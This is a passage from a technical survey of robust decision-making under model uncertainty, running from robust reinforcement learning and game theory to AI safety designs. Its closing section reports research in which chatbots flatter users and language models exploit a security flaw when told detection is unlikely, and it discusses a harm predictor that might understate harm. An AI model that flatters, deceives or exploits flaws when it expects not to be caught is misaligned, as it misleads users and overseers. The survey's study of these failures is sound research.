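Robustness can also change how much data an agent needs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this for agents with a simulator that can produce the next state for any state and action. They counted the samples needed to find a policy whose worst-case value is within *ε* of the best possible worst-case value. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which aims at the best value under the simulator's own probabilities, needs a number of samples proportional to

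$$\frac{Sm}{(1-\beta)^3\varepsilon^2}.$$

The number of samples that robust learning needs depends on how the agent limits the adversary. One limit uses *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. If the limit is *ρ*, the adversary can move a probability of up to *ρ* from the best next states to the worst. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, robust learning then never needs more samples than ordinary learning, and with *β* = 0.95 and *ρ* = 0.2 it needs about a quarter as many.

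The adversary makes the problem easier. In each round it can send the agent to the worst state with probability 0.2, so the benefit of being in a good state lasts about 5 rounds instead of about 20. The states therefore differ less in value, and errors in the estimated probabilities matter less.

The other limit uses the *chi-squared divergence*, which is twice the Gini index. With a limit of about 1 and *β* = 0.95, robust learning needs about 20 times as many samples as ordinary learning. A limit of 1 lets the adversary raise the probability of a rare event, such as a crash, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The agent therefore needs a good estimate of a probability it could otherwise almost ignore. If it has simulated the action 1,000 times, it has probably seen no crash, so its estimated probability of a crash is zero and the adversary cannot raise it. The total variation adversary can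 add up to 0.2 to the probability of a crash whether or not the agent has seen one.

The comparison under total variation covers only the number of samples, not the reward that a cautious policy gives up when the simulator is right. Robust and ordinary learning also have different targets, so an agent may need less data to find a modest robust policy than an excellent ordinary one. Most importantly, the agent can sample any state and action from the simulator, so it never has to explore.

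### Exploring while planning for the worst

Without a simulator, a robust agent can fail because it never discovers what its robust policy should do. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) describes experiments in which an agent had to swing a pendulum upright while an adversary disturbed it. A robust agent that didn't explore never learned the manoeuvre. An optimistic agent that ignored the adversary learned it but did much worse as the disturbances grew stronger.

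Their algorithm, RH-UCRL, treats the two uncertainties differently. It learns a model of the system that predicts the next state and a margin of error, and it repeats four steps:

1. Find the agent's policy that does best against the strongest adversary, assuming that the system behaves as favourably as the margins allow.
2. Find the adversary's policy that does most damage to this policy, assuming that the system behaves as unfavourably as the margins allow.
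3. Run both policies on the real system.
4. Update the model with the results.

Finally, the algorithm returns the policy with the highest pessimistic value of those it has tried. It is optimistic where its model is uncertain, but always plans for an opponent. Curi and colleagues prove that its average loss relative to the best robust policy tends to zero if the margins contain the true system with high probability and shrink fast enough. Their bound on this loss grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

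Experiments compared RH-UCRL with other algorithms on six simulated robots. After training, each policy was frozen and a new adversary was trained against it. On the task of balancing a pendulum, only RH-UCRL produced a policy that withstood the new adversary. No algorithm had the best average performance on every robot.

The adversary has to explore as well. In one variant, it chose whichever pendulum mass looked worst under the average prediction. It settled on a small mass early and never tried another, so the agent learned to handle only light pendulums and did badly with others.

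RH-UCRL has to run real disturbances during training, so a car learning to brake on ice would have to practice on icy roads. Newer work studies agents that can't do this and must learn a robust policy while acting only in the nominal environment. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) measures their progress by *robust regret*, the total gap between the worst-case value of the best robust policy and that of the policies the agent uses. This measure doesn't include the agent's actual rewards, so low robust regret doesn't guarantee good results during training.

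*ORVIT* (2025) identifies an information deficit as the main difficulty. States that the agent rarely sees can become common under the adversary. If a walking robot falls once in 1,000 steps, it needs about 100,000 steps to fall 100 times, yet what it does after a fall may determine its worst-case value. Earlier methods relied on a simulator or on a separate policy that had already explored widely. *ORVIT* needs neither and covers several ways of measuring the distance between models.

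These methods are still catching up with ordinary reinforcement learning. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) notes that optimistic algorithms that improve a policy directly, instead of first estimating values, had guarantees only in the non-robust case. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) also pairs an optimistic learner with a pessimistic adversary, and provides guarantees on both regret and violations.

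### Caution first and exploration later

An exploration bonus is largest at the start, when the agent knows least. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, object that recent online robust methods add such bonuses to their worst-case values, so the early policies may not be robust. In their examples, such as public health programmes, early mistakes do serious damage and the agent can't run many trials. Their agent is therefore cautious at first and explores later.

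Their agent has a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities, which it updates by Bayes' rule. For each state and action, this gives a distribution for the expected value of the next state. The agent plans with a chosen quantile of it:

$$Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + \beta\, \mathrm{Quantile}_\alpha\big(E_p[V(x')]\big).$$

Here *α* is the probability that the true figure lies below the one the agent uses, so a low *α* makes the agent pessimistic and a high *α* makes it optimistic. The table applies this to the action tried 100 times and the one tried 4 times. A success means reaching a state worth 1, and the agent initially considers every chance of success equally likely. The figures are new calculations.

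| Quantile *α* | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.42 | A |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.69 | B |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.89 | B |

The agent switches to B when *α* passes about 29%, so an agent that kept *α* at 10% would go on choosing A. Song and colleagues raise *α* over time, most of all for actions the agent has rarely tried, so the agent eventually tries B.

They prove that the effect of *α* on the estimated values shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of observations. The agent's total regret grows at most in proportion to √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors, measured against either the truly best policy or the best robust one. This bound averages over environments drawn from the agent's initial beliefs, so it is a weaker guarantee for an agent whose initial beliefs are poor. In their simulations, the method performed well both where the agent had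 to explore for a long time and where exploratory mistakes led to large losses.

Song and colleagues state that the risk they address comes from limited data and diminishes as data accumulate. Their agent considers every possible set of transition probabilities, so it can learn the right ones if its states describe the situation fully. If the states omit something that matters, such as whether the road is icy, the quantiles still converge as data accumulate, and the agent becomes confident in an average over dry and icy roads.

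## Players who hedge against wrong models of their opponents, 1996 to 2026

Hedging against another person differs from hedging against an icy road, because the other person's behaviour may depend on how cautious they expect others to be, and they may be hedging too. The usual solution concept for such situations is Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to what the others actually do, so each player in effect has the right model of the others. Since the 1990s, economists and computer scientists have worked out what happens when players doubt that model.

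### A stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Stag pays 4 if the other hunter joins and 0 if not. Hare pays 2.5 either way. Suppose a player's nominal chance that the other joins is 0.8. The expected payoff from stag is 3.2, so a player who trusts this figure hunts stag. A player who uses the multiplier criterion values it at

$$V(\text{stag}) = -\theta \ln\!\left(0.8\,e^{-4/\theta} + 0.2\right).$$

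The table shows how this value falls with *θ* and how high the nominal chance must be for the player to hunt stag. The figures are new calculations.

| Penalty *θ* | Value of stag | Worst-case chance that the other joins | Lowest nominal chance at which the player hunts stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (trust) | 3.20 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.82 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

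With a nominal chance of 0.8, the player switches to hare when *θ* falls below about 2.36.

The coin bettor's caution didn't affect the coin, but here caution changes what the other players face. Suppose people from a large population meet in random pairs. A fifth of them always hunt hare, and the rest hunt stag as long as it seems worthwhile, so the 0.8 chance of meeting a stag hunter is correct. If the willing hunters trust it, they average 3.2 a round. If they all have a *θ* of 2, they need a chance of 0.83 to hunt stag, so they all switch to hare and earn 2.5. Their doubt was unfounded when they acted on it, but now anyone who hunts stag fails. Cooperation doesn't return if the doubt later disappears, because a trusting player seeing the new data also hunts hare.

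A minority of doubters can make all the willing hunters leave. If a quarter of the willing hunters have a *θ* of 2 and the others trust the data, the doubters leave first and the share who join drops from 80% to 60%. Trusting hunters need 62.5%, so they leave too.

This kind of doubt has no effect on a player who is certain. If the nominal chance is exactly 1, the penalty on every other chance is infinite, so stag is worth 4 at any *θ*. But at a nominal chance of 0.99, a player with a *θ* of 0.5 values stag at 2.29 and hunts hare.

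### Doubting the opponent, the payoffs or the rules

Peter Klibanoff's *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games* (1996) gives each player a set of strategies that the opponent might be using. The player ranks their own strategies by the maxmin criterion, which compares the lowest expected payoff each one could yield against that set. In equilibrium, the set must contain the strategy the opponent actually uses. If every player's set contains nothing else, the result is a Nash equilibrium. If a player's set contains every strategy the opponent has, the player chooses a strategy that guarantees the highest possible payoff. Since every Nash equilibrium meets the definition, an equilibrium of this kind exists in any game with finitely many actions.

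This approach also explains why a player might randomise. In an ordinary mixed equilibrium, a player gains nothing by randomising. But in the earlier guessing game that paid 4 or 0, a maxmin player who thinks the opponent could use any strategy strictly prefers tossing a fair coin to making either guess.

If a player's set of possible opponent strategies only has to include the actual one, it can also include strategies that make no sense for the opponent. Suppose a sponsor pays the other hunter enough that joining is always their best choice. They always join, but a player who thinks the chance of this could be anything from 0 to 1 still hunts hare. Kin Chung Lo's definition, also from 1996, rules this out by requiring every strategy in the set to be a best reply for the opponent, given the opponent's own beliefs. The player must then expect the sponsored hunter to join, and therefore hunts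 stag.

*Robust Game Theory* (2006), by Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas, models uncertainty about payoffs rather than about the opponent's strategy. Players know only a range for each payoff and assign no probabilities within it. Each chooses the strategy with the best worst-case payoff against what the others actually do. If the payoff from stag is between 3 and 4 when the other hunter joins, a hunter who expects company 80% of the time values stag at 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and hunts hare. An equilibrium exists in any finite game with bounded payoff ranges. A player's worst-case payoff is the minimum of many linear functions of their own mixed strategy, so it is concave, and the standard existence proof for Nash equilibrium still works.

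Robust Markov games extend the robust Markov decision process to several agents. The next state depends on all the agents' actions, and each agent plans for the worst transition probabilities it considers possible. Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues proposed such games for multi-agent learning in 2020. Each agent has its own worst case, so two agents can plan for opposite errors. Suppose two teams compete for a prize of 1. Each has a nominal one-half chance of winning and allows for an error of up to 0.1 in that chance. Each team then values the contest at 0.4, although one of them is certain to win the prize. Agents also have to learn the effects of joint actions, and ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions in every state.

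| Approach | What each player doubts | What an equilibrium requires | When one exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous beliefs, 1996 | The opponent's strategy | The best worst-case payoff over a set that contains the truth; in Lo's version, only strategies that suit the opponent | Always in finite games |
| Robust games, 2006 | The payoffs | The best worst-case payoff against the others' actual strategies | In finite games with bounded payoff ranges |
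| Robust Markov games | How actions change the state | In every state, the best worst-case total against the others' actual policies | With finitely many states and actions, and a separate limit on the adversary for each state and joint action |

The approaches in the last two rows allow players to be wrong about the game but not about each other, so neither covers the hunter who doubts the 0.8.

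*Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) also uses the phrase "robust equilibrium", but for an equilibrium that remains one after any small change to the game's payoffs. The players in that paper do not doubt their models.

It is hard to tell from behaviour whether real players dislike ambiguity. Bade proves that in two-player games, under a definition that lets players use strategies with unknown odds, someone who sees only the equilibrium outcomes can't tell whether the players dislike ambiguity. Experiments give some indirect evidence. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had people play pairs of one-shot games and found that changes in payoffs that don't affect the Nash equilibrium can greatly change behaviour. *Are the Treasures of Game Theory Ambiguous?* argues that ambiguity can explain these results. The players in its model may overweight good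 outcomes as well as bad ones, which makes the model easier to fit to results that are already known. The paper also acknowledges competing theories in which players make random errors.

### Doubt in the prisoner's dilemma

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) applies the multiplier criterion to players who care about each other. In the main example, both players earn 5 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator 0. Each player values an outcome at their own earnings plus *α* times the other's. Players know their own *α* but not the other's, which their nominal belief treats as uniformly distributed between 0.11 and 1.

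Hashidate counts cooperation as viable if a player's belief puts at least half its weight on partners with an *α* above 0.43. The nominal belief puts 64% of its weight on such partners. Doubt shifts weight towards selfish partners, so this share falls to 57% at *θ* = 20, 36% at *θ* = 5 and 1% at *θ* = 1. Cooperation fails the test when *θ* is below about 10.3, even though the nominal belief is correct and supports cooperation. Hashidate concludes that cooperation based on beliefs is fragile.

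The stag hunt gives the same result, but the prisoner's dilemma example depends on a formula for players who know each other's *α*, which Hashidate describes as an approximation. The adversary also lowers an index of the partner's altruism instead of the player's payoff. Applying the multiplier criterion to the payoff reverses the conclusion, for example when a player with an *α* of 0.5 thinks the partner will cooperate with probability 0.6.

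| Action | If the partner cooperates | If the partner defects | Expected payoff | Value at *θ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 7.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 6.35 |
| Defect | 10.0 | 1.5 | 6.6 | 4.87 |

This player defects if they trust their belief and cooperates if they doubt it. Defecting gives a high payoff only if the partner cooperates. Cooperating is safer for an altruist because, if the partner defects, the partner earns 10 and the player values half of that as their own gain.

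With other payoffs, doubt can end cooperation. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection 0, a lone defector 2 and a lone cooperator −2. Hashidate shows that with *α* spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, everyone cooperating and no one cooperating are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. A player with an *α* of 0.5 and a 0.8 chance of a cooperative partner expects 1.0 from cooperating and 0.8 from defecting. At *θ* = 1, doubt lowers these values to 0.33 and 0.70, so the player defects. In both examples, doubt makes a player more inclined towards the action whose payoff depends less on the partner.

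Hashidate suggests an experiment to separate trust from generosity. Among equally altruistic people with the same beliefs about their partners, those more confident in their beliefs should cooperate more. By the calculation above, this should be true with the second set of payoffs. With the first set, the more confident people should defect more.

### Exploiting an opponent at a limited risk

A poker program can exploit an opponent's mistakes by estimating the opponent's strategy from past hands and computing the best response to it. But that response may lose badly if the estimate is wrong or the opponent changes strategy. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much it loses, relative to equilibrium play, against the opponent who does best against it.

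Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling devised a compromise in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). They solve a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the estimated strategy with probability *ρ* and can otherwise play anything. The solution, a *restricted Nash response*, maximises

$$\rho \times (\text{winnings against the estimate}) + (1-\rho) \times (\text{winnings against the worst opponent}).$$

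No other strategy with the same exploitability can win more against the estimated opponent, because it would then score higher on this sum.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the trade works. In these new calculations, a win pays 1, a loss costs 1, and the player estimates that the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Probability *ρ* | Rock, paper, scissors | Average win if the estimate is right | Average loss against the worst opponent |
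|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy has two thirds of the winnings and a third of the exploitability. In two-player Texas hold'em, Johanson and his co-authors likewise found that restricted responses were much harder to exploit than best responses but still took advantage of the opponent's tendencies. When they had a learning algorithm choose among several counter-strategies during play, it did far better with restricted responses than with plain best responses.

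A worst-case opponent is plausible in poker because one player's loss is the other's gain. In the stag hunt, a partner who deserts a stag hunter earns 2.5 instead of 4. The adversary in the multiplier criterion ignores the partner's payoff, so the hunter guards against a partner who would be acting against their own interests.

### Self-confirming equilibrium with doubted models

By the 2015 theorem, greater aversion to ambiguity never removes a self-confirming equilibrium when players see their own payoffs and trust that one of their models is right. Formenti studies players who fear that all their models are wrong. Each player has a set of conjectures about how the opposing population behaves. For each conjecture, the player computes a robust value of each action, using relative entropy or another penalty, and then averages these values or takes the lowest. As in an ordinary self-confirming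 equilibrium, the player's action must be the best by this measure, and every conjecture in the set must predict exactly the feedback that the action produces, though none of them has to be true.

Formenti proves that such an equilibrium exists if the penalty is continuous, and also if it is relative entropy. With several opponents, a player may fear that the opponents' actions are linked even when the actions are independent. Suppose a hunter needs only one of two partners, and each joins with probability 0.8. The hunt fails 4% of the time if the partners act independently, but 20% of the time if they always act alike.

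Better feedback can only shrink the set of equilibria, because it rules out more conjectures. For example, the hunter with the sponsored partner earns 2.5 from hunting hare whatever the partner does. If the hunter sees only this payoff, the conjecture that the partner never joins fits all the feedback, and hunting hare forever is an equilibrium. If the hunter can also see where the partner went, the only conjecture that fits is that the partner always joins. With relative entropy as the penalty, stag is then worth 4, so hunting hare forever is no longer an equilibrium.

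More doubt, by contrast, can remove equilibria. In Formenti's counterexample, player 1 chooses between a risky action and a safe one. With the risky action, player 1 gets 1 if player 2 goes left and 0 if player 2 goes right. With the safe action, player 1 always gets 0.5. Player 2 gets 1 for going left when player 1 takes the risky action or right when player 1 takes the safe one, and 0 otherwise. Both players see everything. The penalty is *θ* times the squared change in the probability of left.

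Suppose player 1 always takes the risk and player 2 always goes left. With *θ* = 1, the worst case for the risky action is a 0.5 chance of left, which gives it a value of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. This is better than playing safe, so the pair is an equilibrium. With *θ* = 0.4, the worst case is a zero chance of left, and the risky action is worth only 0.4. Player 1 now prefers to play safe, so the pair is no longer an equilibrium. The proof of the 2015 theorem relied on the familiar action keeping its value while the alternatives lost value. Here the familiar action is the risky one, whose payoff depends on the opponent, so it loses the most.

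The counterexample works only if the penalty lets the adversary use events the conjecture rules out. Formenti proves that under relative entropy every Nash equilibrium without randomisation survives any amount of doubt, as it did for the stag hunters who were certain. When the equilibrium is mixed, each increase in doubt replaces it with another mixed equilibrium. If exactly 62.5% of a population hunts stag and everyone can see this, hunters who trust their model are indifferent between stag and hare, so the mixture can last. At *θ* = 4, hunters facing the same mixture value stag at 2.01 and all prefer hare. Their mixed equilibrium has 74% hunting stag, and at *θ* = 2 it has 83%.

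Formenti recovers the 2015 pattern by adding two assumptions: players see their own payoffs, and when they evaluate an action, they rule out any distribution that predicts different feedback from that action than their conjecture does. A hunter who conjectures a 0.8 chance of company expects hunting stag to yield 4 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Any other chance of company predicts different payoff frequencies, so the adversary can't use it, and stag is worth 3.2 at every *θ*.

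Together, the two assumptions remove the effect of doubt about each conjecture and leave only ambiguity over which conjecture is right. Greater aversion to this ambiguity then never removes an equilibrium. Formenti acknowledges that such players behave as if they no longer feared misspecification itself.

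## Doubt about its own model as a design rule for safe AI, 2016 to 2026

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second program called a *reward model* learns to predict which they prefer, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers highly. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so chatbots tend to flatter their users, which is called sycophancy. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, explain it as a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the chatbot keeps flattering because a wrong model of its users fits the approval it gets. If a wrong model can keep a system unsafe, one remedy is to make the system doubt its model. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this since 2016.

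### Flattery that confirms itself

In the sycophancy model, a user states a false belief and the agent either agrees or corrects it. The user approves of agreement with probability *s* and of correction with probability *h*. The agent assumes that these probabilities add up to one, so it can't represent a user who likes both. Each approval of agreement and each disapproval of a correction then counts as evidence that users want agreement. If the agent agrees in a share *σ* of rounds, its best-fitting estimate of the chance that agreement wins approval is

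$$m = \sigma s + (1-\sigma)(1-h),$$

and it agrees whenever *m* is above one half.

Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of correction 80% of the time. An agent that always agrees estimates *m* at 0.6, predicts that users would approve of corrections only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects estimates *m* at 0.2 and keeps correcting. Both habits last, although correcting wins more approval. If users approve of each response less than half the time, the agent always predicts that the other response would do better and keeps switching.

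Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only lasting behaviour if *h* is above one half and *s* is below it. An agent that estimated the two probabilities separately would need only *h* > *s*. The stricter condition covers a quarter of the possible combinations of *h* and *s*, while the looser one covers half. The same mathematics applies to confident falsehoods if the agent assumes that users who like fluent answers dislike accurate ones.

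A second model is about deception. In each round the agent can either report honestly and earn 10, or exploit a security flaw, which earns 100 if it isn't caught and loses 100 if it is. Reporting honestly earns more on average if the chance of being caught is above 0.45. An agent whose model rules out any chance above 0.1 exploits the flaw in every round, however often it is caught, while one whose model rules out any chance below 0.9 never does.

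### What the tests on language models show

Xu and colleagues tested both predictions on six language models, among them GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. In the first test, each language model chose between "agree" and "correct" for 50 rounds and saw its ten most recent choices and scores. The researchers ran this test ten times for each of a hundred combinations of *s* and *h*. The typical rate of agreement with false beliefs was close to zero when *h* was high and *s* low, and close to 100% when *h* was low and *s* high. When both were high, the results varied widely between runs. The language models switched between the two choices most often when both were low.

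These patterns match the theory, but they don't show that the language models confuse agreement with honesty. An agent with no model of its users would produce the same four patterns if it kept any action that succeeded more than half the time and otherwise switched. The language models also learned only from the scores they were shown, which may work differently from the training that makes chatbots flatter people.

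The second test reveals less about what language models believe, because the researchers supplied the beliefs. They told the overconfident agent that its chance of being caught was below 10% and that it rarely changed its mind, even after failures. It then exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when it was certain to be caught. Agents told to assume a risk above 90% almost never exploited it, even when there was no risk. The test shows that language models follow such instructions against the evidence.

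Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should shape an agent's beliefs so that it cannot imagine unsafe behaviour being worthwhile. This uses a self-confirming error as a safety measure, since the pessimistic agent never learns the actual risk. Whether it works also depends on the stakes. If the reward for a successful exploit were 2,000 instead of 100, the exploit would be worth trying at any risk below 0.948, and an agent that believed the risk was 0.9 would try it.

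### Would doubt have helped?

Xu and colleagues don't study agents that doubt their models, so the reasoning and figures here are new. If the agent follows Lanzani's rule, its doubt grows as its models fit the data worse. The agent that always flatters predicts 60% approval and gets 60%, so its model fits perfectly. Its doubt therefore fades to zero, and it goes on flattering.

Doubt about its model wouldn't change the agent's choice between the two responses, even if the model fitted badly. Every response earns either 1 or 0, and at any penalty the multiplier criterion gives a higher value to the response with the higher chance of earning 1. Doubt therefore lowers both values without reversing their order. It could change the decision only if the agent had a third option with a surer reward, such as passing the question to a person.

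The overconfident deceiver, by contrast, gets results that contradict its model when it exploits the flaw. If the true chance of being caught is 0.6 and its model allows at most 0.1, the relative entropy is 0.75 for each exploit. Its doubt grows until it prefers the sure 10. While it behaves honestly, its model makes no mistakes, so the doubt fades and the agent tries again. In the long run, it exploits the flaw in about 26% of rounds with Lanzani's constant *c* at 10, and in about 2.6% with *c* at 1. Doubt of this kind limits the average loss, but that is not enough protection if a single exploit can do irreversible harm.

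### Choosing among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) addresses the risk that a system seeking the highest estimated payoff will choose the actions whose payoff it has most overestimated. A *quantilizer* needs a base distribution of fairly safe actions, such as those people take in the same situation. It ranks these by estimated payoff and picks at random from the top fraction *f*.

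Choosing this way makes no action more than 1/*f* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Any hidden harm, foreseen or not, is therefore on average at most 1/*f* times what it was for ordinary behaviour. Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee has a higher estimated payoff.

Suppose the estimated payoffs of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one ordinary action in 10,000 causes a hidden loss of 50.

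| Fraction *f* | Estimated payoff | Highest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0 |

The guarantee depends only on the base distribution being safe, not on the system's model being nearly right. But the system can't do much that people never do. It is very unlikely to try a cure that only one researcher in a billion would try unless *f* is tiny, and then the guarantee is worthless. The guarantee also weakens quickly over a sequence of choices. Ten actions in a row, each with *f* = 0.1, can make a harmful sequence ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A system can avoid this by ranking whole plans instead of single actions, if it has a safe base distribution of plans.

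### Rewards that leave something out

A designer who writes a reward for a robot usually has a particular environment in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, not as the goal itself. The robot estimates how likely a designer with each possible goal would have been to write this reward for that environment. Goals that lead to the same behaviour there all remain plausible, even if they differ about something the designer never considered. The robot then chooses the plan with the best worst case across a sample of these goals.

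In the main example of "Inverse Reward Design" (2017), the designer considers only grass and dirt, but the robot later meets lava. Suppose a path across one square of lava takes 4 steps, a detour takes 10, and each step carries a penalty of 1. A robot that takes the reward literally assumes no extra penalty for lava and walks across. If the plausible extra penalties are 0, 1 and 20, the worst-case total for the short path is 24, so a cautious robot takes the detour. If the lava is harmless, the detour wastes six steps.

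The robot has to notice that lava is new. If its sensors record lava as dirt, the short path is best under every plausible goal, so planning for the worst case among those goals doesn't help.

### A mentor who does the exploring

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter apply worst-case planning to models of the whole world. Their agent gives each model a Bayesian weight and adds the most probable models to a set until their total weight exceeds a level *β*. It then plans for the worst model in the set. A higher *β* brings in less likely models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

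If an event has never happened, some model that fits all the data predicts that it would end all future rewards. Suppose this model starts with a thousandth of the weight of an otherwise identical model that predicts no harm. The two models fit the data equally well until the event happens, so the ratio stays at one to a thousand. An agent with *β* above 0.999 includes the disastrous model and avoids the event. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with a probability as high as the designer likes, a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing unprecedented events without being told which events are bad.

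Such an agent would normally never learn anything new, like the maxmin agent that stuck to its familiar action. It can therefore let a mentor, such as a human operator, act in its place. If the mentor tries the unfamiliar action and it works, the event is no longer unprecedented and the agent can take that action itself. In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and rarely has to ask for help.

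The agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among things that have happened before, but it can't take a beneficial step that nobody has taken. Its guarantees hold only if the true world is among its models, and Cohen and Hutter have a practical algorithm only for very simple sets of models.

### Worlds that no model describes

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their models, for instance because it contains other agents as complex as themselves. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe the world partially. For example, the hypothesis "the coin lands heads at least 55% of the time" is true of the 0.6 coin, even though the agent has no model of that coin. If the agent bets on heads, the hypothesis implies that it earns at least 0.1 a round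 on average. The agent still has to think of a true partial description, but this is easier than finding a complete one.

The agent averages over the hypotheses it can sensibly weight and takes the worst case within each set. An ordinary maxmin agent that does this can abandon its own plans, like the bettor who agreed to bet on heads and then on tails for a bonus of 0.1 but quit after the first round.

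Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by having the agent store two numbers for each model. One is the probability of what it saw. The other is an offset, which is the average payoff its plan would have earned had it seen something else, multiplied by the probability of seeing something else. Suppose the bettor's first toss lands heads. With the offset included, continuing is worth 0.1 under either coin, while quitting is worth 0.73 under the 0.9 coin and −0.02 under the 0.4 coin. Continuing now has the better worst case, 0.1 against −0.02, so the bettor keeps to its plan.

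Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a first small working version of an infra-Bayesian agent. In their main test, one of two actions earns 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better-looking action also has a small chance of a catastrophe that loses 1,000. The Bayesian agents in the comparison choose whichever action looks best on average. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky and plans for the worse case.

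| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median loss against the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The losses are consistent with runs of 100 rounds, in which a cautious agent forgoes up to 40 in a safe world and a trusting agent loses up to 960 in a risky one. On those figures, caution does better on average if more than 4% of worlds are risky. In mostly safe worlds the infra-Bayesian agent lost almost the full 40, so it hardly ever used the better action.

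Every agent's hypotheses included both safe and risky worlds, so the experiment tests agents with a bad prior but not agents whose hypotheses omit the true world. Aryal and colleagues also test only small problems in which choices don't affect later circumstances.

### Cautious bounds on harm

A separate program can check an agent's actions and block the dangerous ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, studied a guardrail that assigns weights to several theories of the world and blocks an action if any plausible theory gives it too high a chance of harm. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and all theories with greater weight.

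| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| Second | 0.08 | 5% |
| Third | 0.02 | 60% |

In this invented example, the average chance of harm is 1.7%. With *α* = 0.05, the first two theories are plausible and the bound is 5%. With *α* = 0.01, the third theory is also plausible and the bound rises to 60%. A guardrail that limits the chance of harm to 2% allows the action if it uses the average and blocks it if it uses either bound.

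Bengio and colleagues prove that the true chance of harm stays below the bound at all times with probability at least 1 − *δ*, provided that *α* is smaller than *δ* times the true theory's initial weight. If that weight is one in a thousand and *δ* is 5%, *α* has to be below 0.00005. If the designers give the true theory less initial weight, *α* has to be smaller, and the guardrail has to take less probable theories into account.

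The guardrail was tested on an agent choosing among ten actions for up to 25 rounds, in a game that ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. With *α* close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little reward. With *α* close to one, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

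The guarantee fails if the true theory isn't on the list. Suppose a guardrail counts heads as harm and considers only two theories, that the coin lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.4. If the true probability is 0.6, the guardrail's weights settle on 0.4, as the trusting Bayesian's did, so its bound on the probability of harm falls to 40%, below the true 60%.

A later design addresses a different danger, that the program predicting harm might itself have goals and understate harm to further them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor to approximate Bayesian beliefs about a fixed set of data, without ever rewarding it for the consequences of its predictions. They argue that such a predictor would be very unlikely to develop, by accident, the coordinated understatement of harm that a disaster requires.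 They calculate that the probability is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data equally well, multiplied by the factor by which training might raise that share. They give reasons to expect both numbers to be small but don't measure either.

This guarantee is relative to what the data support. If the data contain too little about a hazard, an honest predictor will fail to block it, and the 2026 paper explicitly excludes such honest mistakes from its scope.

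### Reward models that agree on a mistake

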